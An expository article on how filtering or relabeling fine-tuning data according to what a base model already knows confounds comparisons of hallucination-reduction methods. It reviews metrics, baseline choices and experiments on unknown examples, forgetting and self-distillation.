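# Filtering and relabeling training data by what a model knows: an uncontrolled variable in comparisons of factuality methods

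## How training data enters a comparison of factuality methods

Large language models sometimes generate text that is fluent, specific and false, which researchers call hallucination. Since about 2023, researchers have published many training methods meant to reduce it. They usually support a new method by comparing the model it produces with a baseline, which is the same starting model after ordinary training. Many of these methods also change the training data first, according to what the starting model already knows. That change can lower the measured hallucination rate by itself, so it is often unclear how much of a published gain comes from the training method.

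*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" in a narrower sense, for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt. Under this definition, an answer that is wrong only because it is outdated is a factual error but not a hallucination. Comparisons of training methods usually count wrong answers without making this distinction.

### The stages of training

A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The result is called the base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that errors begin at this stage even if every sentence in the corpus is true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Their analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the base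 model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate given answers to given prompts. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), so training raises the probability of y whether or not the base model had learned the fact in it. Answers that come with the dataset are called gold answers. A common conjecture is that gold answers full of unfamiliar facts teach a model to assert things it has no grounds for.

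In preference training, a person or an automatic judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used version.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention (a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge) and −1 for a wrong answer. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, a cruder reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer scores both at the average, and training favors neither. With 0 for the abstention,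 the average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above it and training makes abstaining more likely.

In a factuality comparison, two models that have been through some version of these stages answer the same benchmark questions, and each receives a score for its replies. The better score counts as evidence for the method used to train that model. This inference is valid only if the models differ in no other way that affects the score.

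### How researchers judge what a base model knows

Researchers usually test what a model knows by asking it questions and checking its answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit procedure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, questions with a single correct answer from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts.

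A base model has had no training in following instructions, so each question came after four solved questions of the same kind, a "4-shot" prompt. Because the choice of those four affects the answer, Gekhman and colleagues drew ten random sets and recorded one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones for each, giving 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step (temperature T = 0), while sampling adds randomness (here T = 0.5). P<sub>Correct</sub>(q, a; M, T) estimates how likely model M is to give the gold answer a to question q at temperature T. It is the fraction of answers at that temperature that match a, and it determines which of the four categories the question falls into.

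| Category | Definition | Question and gold answer | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda with others |
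| WeaklyKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 0 at T = 0, above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 0 at every T | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

The first three categories make up the known examples. In EntityQuestions, the four categories had shares of 24%, 23%, 17% and 36%, in the order of the table.

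A fact is no longer labeled Unknown if just one of 170 answers is correct. But answers are checked by exact string match, which can miss correct answers that are worded differently, so a known fact can still be labeled Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the gold answer and 4 gave a different level of detail. The Unknown label was mostly reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, their models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

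Other studies test differently for what a model knows, so the same fact in the same model can count as known in one study and unknown in another. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, ask each training question once and call it uncertain if the prediction doesn't match the gold answer. This rule would classify every WeaklyKnown fact and many MaybeKnown ones as unknown. Wei and colleagues draw 256 samples and count a question as unknown only if all of them fail. For long answers, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, test each claim separately. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one.

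### Three ways to change the training data

Ordinary SFT would train on the Benedict question unchanged, even though PaLM 2-S never answered it correctly. The table shows what each curation step does to the training text.

| Step | Question | Answer the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |
| Knowledge-aware filtering | (removed) | (removed) |
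| Relabeling by replacement | Where is Benedict located? | I don't know |
| Relabeling by addition | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County. Are you sure you accurately answered the question […]? I am unsure |
| Self-generated target | Where is Benedict located? | Louisiana |

Knowledge-aware filtering removes training content that the base model does not know, which shrinks the dataset unless more data is added. For long answers, filtering can remove individual claims. In Recall Rewrite, a method from Becker and colleagues, a second model rewrites each gold answer without the claims unknown to the base model. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, 79.4% of the claims that depend on knowledge remained. When too little remained to answer the prompt, the rewriting model could return a refusal, so a filtering procedure can also relabel examples.

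"Relabeling" refers to two different interventions, both of which keep the question. One replaces the unfamiliar fact in the training text with an abstention. The other, which Zhang and colleagues use for their main *R-Tuning* results, still trains the model to write "Hubbard County" but adds an expression of doubt. Known examples get "I am sure" in the same position.

Self-generated targets replace the gold answer with text from the model itself, on the assumption that a model's own output stays within what it knows. The "Louisiana" example shows that this assumption can fail, and Becker and colleagues distinguish two reasons. A base model can make up claims it has no knowledge behind, and it can also hold false beliefs. Some methods sample many outputs and select among them. In one baseline of Wei and colleagues, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each training question, and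 the researchers keep one that ends in the correct answer, or one that ends in "I don't know" if the question lies outside the model's knowledge. That baseline combines self-generation with relabeling, and it still uses the gold answers for selection.

### What the scores measure

Benchmarks of short factual questions typically sort replies into correct, wrong and abstained, with counts C, W and A and total N. Overall accuracy is C/N, which gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers who optimize for accuracy end up training models to guess.

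Accuracy on answered questions, C/(C + W), leaves out abstentions. The benchmark *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) calls this "correct given attempted" and uses the F1 score, its harmonic mean with overall accuracy, as the final result. For *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues also report average precision. This metric averages the share of correct answers above successive confidence cutoffs, so it is higher when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

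Coverage is the share of questions answered, (C + W)/N, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, W/(C + W). Both measures come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline an input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies this approach to image recognition. The user sets a tolerable risk, and the classifier rejects as many images as it must to stay within that limit.

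"Hallucination rate" has no standard formula. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers given, W/(C + W), which is the same as risk. Wei and colleagues divide them by all questions, W/N. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, divide them by the questions the model did not get right, which is W/(W + A) if no answer is partially correct. The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. In the *HalluLens* test of short questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83% of the time and was wrong in 48% of the answers it gave, while GPT-4o refused 4% and was wrong in 45%. Of all questions, Llama answered 9% correctly and GPT-4o 53%. GPT-4o is slightly better by the first formula. Recomputing the rates from the same replies gives Llama about 8% and GPT-4o about 43% by the second formula, and about 9% and 91% by the third.

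Long answers need a different measure because one biography can contain thirty claims of mixed quality. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a response into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and compute the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average share over the prompts it responds to. Min and colleagues warn that a model may raise its score by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts. The version that Becker and colleagues use counts a refusal as fully supported. On 500 requests for biographies, their Recall Rewrite model scored 76.4 with 252 refusals, while standard SFT scored 34.1 with 4 refusals. Without the refusals, the scores are roughly 52 and 34, so more than half of the 42-point gain comes from the credit for refusing. The refusals fell almost entirely on people about whom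 the standard model had hallucinated, but random refusals would have received the same credit.

In a hypothetical example of this problem, a model answers 1,000 questions, 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. A script then replaces a random half of the answers with "I don't know", leaving 200 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 500 abstentions. The FActScore rows treat each answer as a single claim.

| Score | Formula | All answered | Half withheld at random |
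|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | C/N | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | C/(C + W) | 40% | 40% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the two above | 40% | 27% |
| Coverage | (C + W)/N | 100% | 50% |
| Risk, or hallucination rate in Bang and colleagues | W/(C + W) | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate in Wei and colleagues | W/N | 60% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues | W/(W + A) | 100% | 37.5% |
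| Correct minus wrong | (C − W)/N | −20% | −10% |
| FActScore, original | average over responses | 40% | 40% |
| FActScore, refusals count as supported | average over all prompts | 40% | 70% |

Four scores improve even though the script had no information about which answers were wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, attribute this to how each score counts an abstention. Overall accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate over all questions counts it as a correct one, and the difference between the two counts it as halfway between wrong and correct. The difference rises here only because the model is wrong more often than it is right. For a model with 600 correct answers, it would fall from 20% to 10%. Jackson and colleagues, who use this difference as their main index, note that a model that abstained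 on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested.

A model can't be expected to improve its risk or accuracy on answered questions by abstaining at random, but these metrics don't measure how many questions it answers. One model may answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might do just as well on the 5% it is most confident about, so some recent studies compare risk at equal coverage.

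### The confound

A confound is a second difference between two groups that could have produced the result credited to the first. Data curation is a strong candidate in factuality comparisons because it can change the score substantially even when the training objective stays the same. Wei and colleagues trained two of their baselines with the same SFT loss on the same questions, but for one they replaced the gold answer with "I don't know" wherever all 256 samples had failed. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and no retrieval, averaged over four benchmarks, relabeling reduced wrong answers from 78.7% of questions to 11.3% and correct answers from 21.3% to 9.8%. If someone had combined the relabeled data with a new loss function and compared the result with plain SFT, they could have credited the new loss with a 67-point drop in wrong answers that relabeling alone achieves.

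Researchers sometimes flag the problem themselves. Becker and colleagues call their comparison with Alibaba's own Qwen 3 Instruct model uncontrolled, because that model differs from theirs in its instruction data and its later training stages, and possibly in exposure to the benchmarks. The difficulty is harder to see when the curation is part of the proposed method and the baseline never received it. The smallest version, again with invented numbers, looks like this:

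| Model | Training method | Training data | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New method | Curated | 20% |
| B | Plain SFT | Raw | 40% |
| Not trained | Plain SFT | Curated | ? |

Model A, trained with the new method on curated data, beats model B, which had neither, by 20 points. These two scores don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. That requires a third model, trained on the curated data without the new method. If it scored 20%, as A did, curation would account for the whole gap. If it scored 40%, as B did, curation alone would have had no effect.

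## Four views of what a fair baseline must share with the method

Training that third model is one way to make the comparison fair, but not all researchers build their baselines that way. Most papers report a baseline without defending the choice, so readers have to infer from it what the researchers think a method and its baseline should have in common.

A few papers discuss this problem. *FINER* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, notes that hallucination methods are difficult to compare fully fairly because they often use different base models and training data. It therefore retrains its own method on LLaVA-1.5-7B for a more direct comparison. The data still differed, because Phi-4-14B had curated its 40,000 examples, while Gemini Vision Pro and GPT-4 had curated the data of two rival methods. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines five methods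 for text models and finds that none shares a model or dataset with all the others. The methods' metrics also differ. Three resemble precision, the share of a model's assertions that are correct, while one gives credit for refusals and one excludes them.

For models A and B from the example above, four views of fairness lead to different baselines:

| View | What to compare model A with |
|---|---|
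| Whole pipeline | Plain SFT on the raw data, which is model B |
| Same data | Plain SFT on A's curated data |
| Equal coverage | A baseline that answers the same share of questions as A |
| Forgetting | Plain SFT on the raw data, run so that the model keeps what it already knew |

### The whole pipeline

On one view, testing what the model knows and editing the data accordingly are steps of the method like any other, so a baseline that includes them already contains part of the method. FAITH, one of the five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, consists of an estimator, SFT, a reward model, reinforcement learning and a final component that corrects answers using retrieved text. A developer who adopts FAITH adopts all of it, and so wants to know whether the whole method gives better results than ordinary fine-tuning.

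Another, more practical reason to leave curation out of the baseline is that a curated dataset depends on what one particular model knows, while the raw data is the same for every model. In their 2026 study of abstention, Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" labels are tied to the checkpoint (the saved state of a model) that produced them. The Benedict question would get such a label for the base model that Gekhman and colleagues tested, but the training data for a model that knows the answer should keep "Hubbard County".

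Developers may also have good reasons to keep their existing data. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off* (2025) reports that removing unfamiliar content makes a model more truthful but less helpful. Its method, UNIT, trains the model to report its uncertainty after the response. Ordinary fine-tuning on the unedited dataset is the natural comparison for a developer who would otherwise train that way.

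The main baseline for *R-Tuning* follows this logic. Zhang and colleagues call it "Vanilla" and fine-tune it on all the questions with their gold answers, which they describe as the traditional method. Some recent papers use similar baselines. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains Mistral-7B to follow instructions about how factual its answer should be. Its two baselines get no such training. One is given only the question, and the other also gets the same factuality instructions. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares its method, F-DPO, with standard DPO, which has no factuality supervision, and with the same checkpoint before any additional training.

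A better score in such a comparison supports the claim that the whole pipeline works better than the ordinary alternative for this base model and dataset. It doesn't show which part is responsible. For F-DPO, the gain could come from the extra information about which answers are factual or from the way the new objective uses it. For *Factuality on Demand*, it would help to compare against a model trained on the same generated answers without the factuality instructions.

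*R-Tuning* is an easier case because it uses the standard SFT loss. Its training differs from Vanilla's only in the added text about certainty, so comparing the two measures the effect of adding that text. But the comparison can't show whether "I am unsure" has to appear on the right questions. A control arm that assigns the same expressions at random would test that.

### The same data

The claim that one training objective leads to fewer hallucinations than another is narrower than the same claim about whole pipelines, because it concerns only how a model learns from a given set of examples. If the examples also differ, and examples by themselves affect how much a model hallucinates, the comparison can't support the narrower claim.

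Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a model hallucinates, its answers tend to resemble those given for unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on confident, specific answers to these examples tends to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way, while one fine-tuned on "I don't know" tends to give that answer instead. Replacing the answers in the fine-tuning data therefore changes the model's behavior even if the loss function stays the same.

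*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* describes a different mechanism, which also applies to facts that were in the pretraining corpus. On this account, even an entirely true dataset can make a model less factual. If the base model stored a fact poorly, training on it can teach the model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer. Asked where a small town is, such a model might give a typical answer to questions of that form, even if it has the right one stored.

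In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues likewise observe that SFT on more factual answers does not necessarily produce a more factual model. They attribute this to outside answers, which can contain information the model does not know. They therefore replace gold answers with the base model's own output, but only for prompts that require factual knowledge.

The baseline should therefore train on the same curated examples with the ordinary objective. Becker and colleagues instead compare ways of curating data, so they use the same 3,468 conversation openings, loss and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every model and change only the target answers. They still call this comparison "correlational" with respect to what the targets contain. In a separate experiment, they vary the share of known claims while keeping the numbers of refusals and other answers fixed. The number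 of claims per answer still varies, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones.

When the method and the baseline use the same data, a lower hallucination rate supports the claim that the new objective helps on that data. Its effect on raw data is a separate question. Suppose a new loss gives less weight to answers that are unfamiliar to the model. If filtering has already removed those answers, the comparison may show no gain, even though the loss might have worked as well as filtering on the raw data. In that case, a developer could reasonably prefer the loss to filtering, since it would avoid the need to test what the model knows.

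Training on the same text is also not enough if the base models differ, because one model may already know a fact that is new to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so two runs can share the questions and the starting model but not the answers.

### Equal coverage

Relabeling usually makes a model answer fewer questions, and filtering can too if it leaves refusals in the data. A model may then score better only because it abstains more, so Zhang and colleagues compare risk at the same coverage in their abstention study.

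Training a model to abstain normally fixes its coverage and risk at one value each. The baseline answers every question, and a separate confidence estimator scores each answer. The researchers withhold the lowest-scoring answers until the baseline's coverage matches the trained model's. Then they compare the share of wrong answers among the answers each model gives.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues computed their model's accuracy only on the questions it answered, but computed Vanilla's accuracy on the whole test set. They also scored the untrained checkpoint on just the questions the *R-Tuning* model had answered. This second comparison uses the same questions for both models, but the *R-Tuning* model's refusals determined which ones. A comparison at equal coverage would require the baseline to make its own selection. Their average precision scores are less affected by this problem because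 they are computed from all the answers of both models, ranked by confidence.

Equal coverage still leaves two possible reasons for a lower risk, which the abstention study separates with an exact formula. For two methods applied to the same starting model, risk at coverage c is

r(c) = r<sub>0</sub>/c − G<sub>ans</sub> − ((1 − c)/c) × G<sub>dis</sub>

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. G<sub>ans</sub>, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions it answered. G<sub>dis</sub>, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

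The hypothetical model from the last section, with 400 correct answers and 600 wrong ones, shows how the two can produce the same result. In each row, the model withholds 500 of its 1,000 answers, so coverage is 50%.

| What the method does | Originally wrong, among the 500 withheld | Net corrections among the rest | Wrong, among the 500 given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds at random | 300 | 0 | 300 | 60% |
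| Chooses well what to withhold | 400 | 0 | 200 | 40% |
| Withholds at random, answers better | 300 | 100 | 200 | 40% |

The last two methods have the same coverage and risk, but only one can identify which answers are likely to be wrong. A comparison at equal coverage therefore supports the claim that a user who gets the same number of answers will get fewer wrong ones, but not the claim that the model has learned when to abstain. To test the second claim, Zhang and colleagues recommend a stronger baseline, in which a model is trained only for accuracy and a separate estimator is then used to withhold answers.

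One objection to this baseline is that it has a component the trained model lacks. The estimator may need several sampled answers per question, or a small classifier trained on answers already marked correct or wrong. A poor estimator makes the baseline look worse, so the result depends partly on which estimator the researchers choose. However, a developer can adjust its threshold later, which is hard to do with a model that has learned a fixed rate of abstention.

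For long answers, the share of prompts answered only partly measures coverage, because a model can also say less in each answer. With Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues got more refusals and fewer supported claims in total. A fair comparison of biographies would have to account for both.

### Forgetting

The fourth view starts from what happens during training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. They count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

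Their example is an invented city, Bergadena. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start to place Milan in Greece too, because it represents the two names in similar ways. In their simplified mathematical account, the effect of one training step on an old fact is the product of two terms. One depends on the answers involved, and the other is the overlap between the model's representations of the new name and the old one, so the old fact is unaffected if the overlap is zero.

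Kaplan and colleagues also found that the model learns the format of the task in the first one or two epochs (passes through the data) and most of the new facts later. This suggests three ways to limit the damage without removing any examples:

- Early stopping ends training once the model has learned the task, before it has absorbed many new facts.
- Freezing layers prevents part of the network from changing. Kaplan and colleagues train only the attention layers, which lets the model learn the task but almost none of the new facts.
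- Self-distillation adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy. The loss becomes L<sub>task</sub> + λL<sub>distill</sub>, where L<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary loss on the gold answers, L<sub>distill</sub> measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If these methods work, a curated dataset can beat plain SFT just because the plain run went on too long or changed too much of the network. Kaplan and colleagues do not present this as a rule for choosing baselines, but it follows from their account. Before crediting curation, researchers should check that it prevents errors that well-run training on the raw data would not.

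Such a comparison provides little evidence about how a model handles facts it never knew. A model could keep all of its old knowledge and still invent a location for Benedict, which would not be a hallucination under Kaplan and colleagues' definition. Yet relabeling is supposed to help with questions about facts the model never knew.

The same limitation affects their argument against the behavioral explanation that SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. They trained models on equal numbers of invented facts about either city-like names or random identifiers, and the city-like names caused far more forgetting. A general habit of answering would not easily explain this difference. But the experiment measured the loss of old facts, so it does not rule out that the models also became more willing to guess about things they had never known.

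The self-distillation baseline also involves some curation. In the main experiment, the frozen copy had trained for one epoch on only HighlyKnown examples, which the researchers had selected using SliCK. The penalty also pulls the model toward the frozen copy's predictions, which is close to training on self-generated targets. A cleaner test of this view would use a frozen copy trained briefly on the raw data.

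### The questions that divide the views

Which baseline is adequate for a given claim depends partly on facts that experiments can establish.

If dropping unknown examples does little by itself to reduce errors, a baseline trained on unfiltered data is good enough for most purposes. If it reduces errors compared with a long training run but not with one that stopped early, the forgetting view is right about filtering, and researchers who report a gain from filtering need to say how long their baseline trained.

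Self-generated text sometimes helps, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned what the text contains. It may also help because the model assigns its own text high probability, so training on it changes the network less, whether or not the content is true. A fair baseline needs answers with equally familiar facts if the content matters, but if the small change is what matters, self-distillation on the gold answers might work just as well.

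A relabeled model may have learned to recognize the questions it would get wrong, or it may have learned only to say "I don't know" more often or on kinds of questions that happen to be difficult. Training the model itself to abstain is unnecessary unless the relabeled model has lower risk than a plain model with the same coverage and a good confidence estimator.

Do gains credited to a training objective remain when both models have the same data and coverage? If most of them do, the objective is a real cause of the gains, though the usual comparisons with raw-data baselines overstate its effect. If most of them disappear, developers could get most of the improvement by training on the curated data with an ordinary loss.

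## Does removing unknown examples reduce errors by itself?

Gekhman and colleagues ran the first experiment to isolate the effect of Unknown examples. They varied the share of these examples in a fine-tuning dataset and kept the rest of the setup the same. They used 12 of the relations in EntityQuestions, such as a person's birthplace or spouse, and every training set had 6,142 examples. They set the share of Unknown examples separately within each relation, so every set had the same mix of question types.

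They trained PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at the epoch where it did best on separate development questions, which fell between the 5th and the 10th. They measured hallucination by accuracy on test questions about people and places that appear nowhere in the training sets. Training can't supply the answers to those questions, so a trained model that scores lower than another has mostly lost answers the base model could give.

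### Unknown examples do their damage late

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long training lasted. The sets were all the same size, so those with more Unknown examples also had fewer Known ones, and either difference could explain the drop. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the Unknown examples from each set, without replacing them, and trained again. With early stopping, the filtered and unfiltered sets led to almost the same accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained on unfiltered sets were clearly less accurate, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

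The filtered sets were smaller, so 50 epochs on them involved fewer training steps, but the shorter training probably doesn't explain why those models lost less accuracy. In another run, with a full-size set of 6,142 MaybeKnown examples, accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points between early stopping and epoch 50.

The damage comes late because the model learns Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. At the point of early stopping, it reproduced most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear equation to the accuracy after each epoch, across all the training sets:

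accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × N<sub>kn</sub>/|D| − 8.3 × N<sub>unk</sub>/|D|

Here N<sub>kn</sub> and N<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. An Unknown example has no effect in this equation until the model has learned it. The fit is good, with an R² of 0.86. For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, learning the whole Unknown half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy for that mix fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is also 4.2 points. (This isn't an independent test, since runs like this one determined the coefficients.)

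Accuracy also dropped on seven relations that the training sets did not contain, so learning where unfamiliar places are can apparently make a model worse at naming a company's founder. On these relations, the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0, and the drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the original relations.

These results come from one base model and answers a few words long. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher and lower learning rates and found the same pattern, but they left other models and long answers to later work.

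### Why the strictest filter is not the best

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the safest training set is one with only the facts the model knows best. They trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. They also trained on the natural mix, in which the categories have the same shares as in EntityQuestions.

| Training examples | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
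|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model trained on HighlyKnown examples scored about 3 points lower than the one trained on MaybeKnown examples. Both answered over 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, so the difference came largely from the MaybeKnown test questions, where the model trained on HighlyKnown examples got 60.1% right and the other got 69.9%. A model seems to need training on facts it recalls unreliably, not just on ones it always answers correctly, to recall other unreliable facts later.

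Kaplan and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. After training on HighlyKnown facts only, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 15% to 4 or 5%. Ordinary training on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left it at about 14%. A strict filter can therefore itself cause errors, although a benchmark of well-known facts would not reveal them.

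The boundary between Known and Unknown is also the wrong cutoff, at least in long runs. SliCK classes WeaklyKnown examples as known, yet training on them for 50 epochs reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions from 95.0% to 73.5%. Training on Unknown examples reduced it from 95.6% to 55.8%.

With early stopping, the natural mix did as well as the best filtered set for this model and dataset, even though more than a third of the natural mix's examples were Unknown. (The difference of 0.1 points is not statistically significant.) The strictest filter did 3 points worse than no filtering, also with early stopping.

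### Keeping the unknown examples

Filtering also prevents the model from learning the facts in the removed examples. Kaplan and colleagues looked for ways to train on the unfiltered data without the damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples from four relations, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
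|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary SFT without the Unknown examples | (not trained on them) | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Removing the Unknown examples raised held-out accuracy by almost 18 points. Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, produced most of that gain without filtering the data. But in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers no longer prevented the forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer.

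Self-distillation is the more interesting rival to filtering because the model still learns the new facts. At each position in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The penalty compares the probabilities from the frozen earlier copy with those from the model in training:

L<sub>distill</sub> = τ² × average over positions of KL(p<sub>frozen</sub> ‖ p<sub>current</sub>)

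The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ divides the scores before the softmax, and a lower value puts more weight on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used τ = 0.5 and gave the penalty the same weight as the ordinary loss (λ = 1). A smaller λ made the model learn the new facts faster but forget more old ones, and a larger λ did the opposite.

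The self-distillation penalty seems to work by protecting the model's ranking of the plausible answers, and not just by keeping the network from changing much. Kaplan and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the weights, and the best such method reached only 82.6% on the held-out facts. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 83.4%. They then applied the self-distillation penalty to only the 76 tokens that the frozen copy ranked most likely at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. This limited the loss of known facts to about 3 points, matching the full penalty. With 76 random tokens, the loss was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

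Filtering still gave the highest held-out accuracy, 18 points above ordinary SFT but only 5 points above self-distillation. Self-distillation therefore achieved most of filtering's gain in this experiment without removing the unknown examples. The two methods were even closer on MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy fell from about 64% to about 60% with filtering, 58% with self-distillation and 43% with ordinary SFT.

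### What causes the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The behavioral explanation is that SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, so the number of unknown examples should matter but not their subject. The limited-capacity explanation is that new facts should push out old ones once there are enough of them, regardless of subject. The interference explanation is that a new fact mainly damages stored facts about similar names.

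They tested these explanations by training models on between a thousand and a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the invented places had city-like names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The models learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on known places by 39 points, and the random identifiers reduced it by about 4. Neither limited capacity nor the behavioral explanation easily accounts for so large a difference.

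A finer test gave the same result. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers, producing four levels of resemblance to real cities. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
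|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Replacing the countries with invented ones made little difference, so the damage depends much more on the names in the questions than on the answers.

This is good evidence for interference within one type of question. It is less clear that interference explains why training on unfamiliar locations made PaLM 2-S worse at questions about founders, since the names may have little in common. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted that result as a change in behavior, in which the model learned to give answers without grounds.

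Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe another way the damage could spread. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and used additional pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. This let them control what the model had seen, which researchers working with real facts have to estimate. They used 1,000 of the familiar people for fine-tuning and the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

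When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by an average of 56% relative to a model trained only on known people. Accuracy fell by about 1% on the other three attributes, for which the training examples were still known, and by about 9% on real questions from EntityQuestions.

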